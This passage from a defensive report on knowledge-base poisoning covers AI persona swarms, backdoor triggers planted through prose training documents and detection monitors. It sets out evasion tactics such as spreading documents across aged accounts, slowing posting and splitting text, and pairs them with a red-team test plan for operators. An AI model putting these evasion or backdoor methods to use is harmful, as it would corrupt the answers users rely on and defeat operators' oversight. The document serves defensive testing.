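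AI agents could do this work with little human time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and identity. Personas that write in different styles and post at different hours could evade detectors that look for similar accounts, and an attacker could train them to imitate a grassroots movement.

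Agents still cannot make an account age faster, so an attacker who needs a six-year-old account and won't wait has to buy or steal one. Phone numbers, internet addresses and domain names still cost money, so attackers are tempted to reuse them.

It is also unclear how many attackers work this way. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of fully autonomous swarms already exist in early form, but nobody has shown that such swarms are in wide use.

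AI personas may even leave the traces that existing detectors look for. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network in which ten AI operatives promoted a candidate among 40 ordinary users. As the operatives became better organised, these traces grew stronger: their network became denser, their posts became more alike and they re-shared the same content more often. Telling them who their teammates were had almost as much effect as letting them discuss and vote on strategy. But nobody had told the operatives to hide. By contrast, *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) describes bots that learn by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding detection.

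An account's habits may be harder to disguise than its text. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied Reddit accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran influence campaigns. A classifier that used only the accounts' sequences of actions scored 94.9 percent on a measure combining precision and recall, against 91.2 percent for one that used their text. The action-based classifier also lost less accuracy when the accounts tried to evade detection. However, Reddit shows a long series of posts and replies for each user, while many knowledge bases record only uploads.

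### Does hiding weaken the attack?

Some researchers argue that hiding an attack better makes it weaker. If this were always true, evasion would be a much smaller threat to operators.

Ahad and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. They added a monitor to their simulated company that scores each document by how varied the queries that retrieve it are. The planted policy came up for all three agents' queries, while each legitimate document came up for at most one kind of query. They then made 25 altered versions of the policy meant to lower its score. The more a version lowered the score, the more the attack weakened (the correlation was 0.86). Eleven versions scored below the alarm threshold, and none of them still worked.

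However, the argument covers only single documents. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could, with more effort, escape the monitor by planting several narrow documents, one for each agent. Spreading out documents to evade CleanBase also made attacks less successful, but only by about a fifth.

Other experiments found no such penalty. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned training documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, a format that a filter could look for. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, which gave a filter very little to look for. With one type of trigger, the agent ran the command for 92.7 percent of prompts after training on the prose documents and 3.2 percent after training on the imitation conversations. In the MemPoison tests, dormant records also did better than direct ones, with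 or without a defence, but the comparison is loose because the two kinds of attack had different aims.

Adding harmless documents can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave a small model extra training on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, and the request for each list came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests that didn't mention Michael, the model responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned him and to none of the others. The model probably learned from the ordinary lists that the name set the poisoned ones apart.

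An investigator who trained a test model on the suspicious documents alone would therefore have concluded that they were harmless. The experiment used thousands of poisoned examples and clean data of the same kind, so its result may not apply to a few planted web pages.

These results are easier to reconcile if the penalty for evasion depends on what the detector measures. An attacker who makes a planted passage less similar to its target question to avoid a cluster filter also makes it harder to retrieve. But basic RAG does not use arrival times or writers' identities, so waiting sixty days or using five accounts takes time and money without making the passages harder to retrieve or less persuasive. The penalty is therefore likely to be smallest for evading metadata tests, unless the system also ranks passages by source or limits how many each writer can supply.

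### A test plan for defenders

An operator can test these evasions on a private copy of the knowledge base, using invented facts that would harm nobody if they leaked.

1. Collect at least a year of real logs, including news events and bulk imports. Use the earlier months to set a threshold with a false-positive rate of, for example, 1 percent, and the later months to check it. With 1,000 clean groups, the measured rate will usually be within 0.6 points of the true one.
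2. Create planted campaigns and give them realistic metadata, such as account ages and posting hours copied from ordinary writers. Invented metadata may be too easy to spot.
3. Start with the easiest campaign in the table below and change one factor at a time.
4. Change the factors together.
5. For every campaign, record the recall, whether the false answer appeared, and what the attacker would have had to spend.

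| Factor | Easiest to detect | Harder | Harder still | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 10 documents | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Time spread | One day | One week | 60 days | One year |
| Writers | One new account | One old account | A new account for each document | An old account for each document |
| Similarity | Near-copies | Reworded | As different as possible | Split into harmless parts |

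The order within each row is a guess that the test should check. Changing one factor at a time requires 13 combinations, and testing every combination requires 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. With 100 campaigns for each combination, the measured recall could be off by about 10 points. An operator who can't run all 256 can cover every pair of settings with 16 well-chosen combinations. Single-document attacks need a separate test, because one document has no spread or similarity to measure.

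Step 4 is essential because when an attacker evades one signal, the others can still reveal the attack. MemShield, for instance, lost far more recall when the attacker evaded all three of its features than when the attacker changed only one. A test that stopped at step 3 would not have shown this.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested all 432 combinations of seven settings, including the retriever, the number of passages and the language model. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted passage by about 9 percentage points. A retriever that follows links between documents lowered that chance by 17 points compared with a keyword search. Copying the poison into a second database strengthened the attack, while adding a clean database weakened it. The test used only 100 pairs of questions, so an operator should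 repeat it with the settings and documents of the real system.

Recall alone can be misleading, because a campaign that escapes detection may no longer work. The figure that matters is the share of campaigns that escape and also change the answer:

harmful escapes = (1 − recall) × success rate of the campaigns that escape

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Campaign of five documents | Recall | Success if missed | Harmful escapes | Accounts | Days |
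|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one writer | 95% | 90% | 4.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, one writer | 80% | 90% | 18% | 1 | 60 |
| Slow, five writers | 40% | 90% | 54% | 5 | 60 |
| Slow, five writers, varied text | 15% | 60% | 51% | 5 | 60 |

The operator should concentrate on the third campaign and might limit how many passages new accounts can supply. The last campaign has the lowest recall, but varying the text weakened that attack so much that the attacker would do slightly better without the variation. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the realistic aim of such defences is to make attacks more expensive, and the last two columns show whether a change achieves that. If the new limit forces the attacker to use old accounts, the attack has become more expensive even if recall hasn't improved.

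Simulators could supply some of the campaigns. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that runs influence campaigns with up to 100,000 AI agents and records each agent's actions, so a tester would know exactly which accounts were working together. Its ordinary users are also simulated, so testers should still measure the false-positive rate on real logs.

The operator should give the detector's design to a few people who didn't build it and let them plan campaigns within a fixed budget of accounts and days. CleanBase, for example, failed almost completely against an attacker who knew everything about it. At least one test campaign should come from an account with a long and honest record, because most of its metadata will look reassuring.
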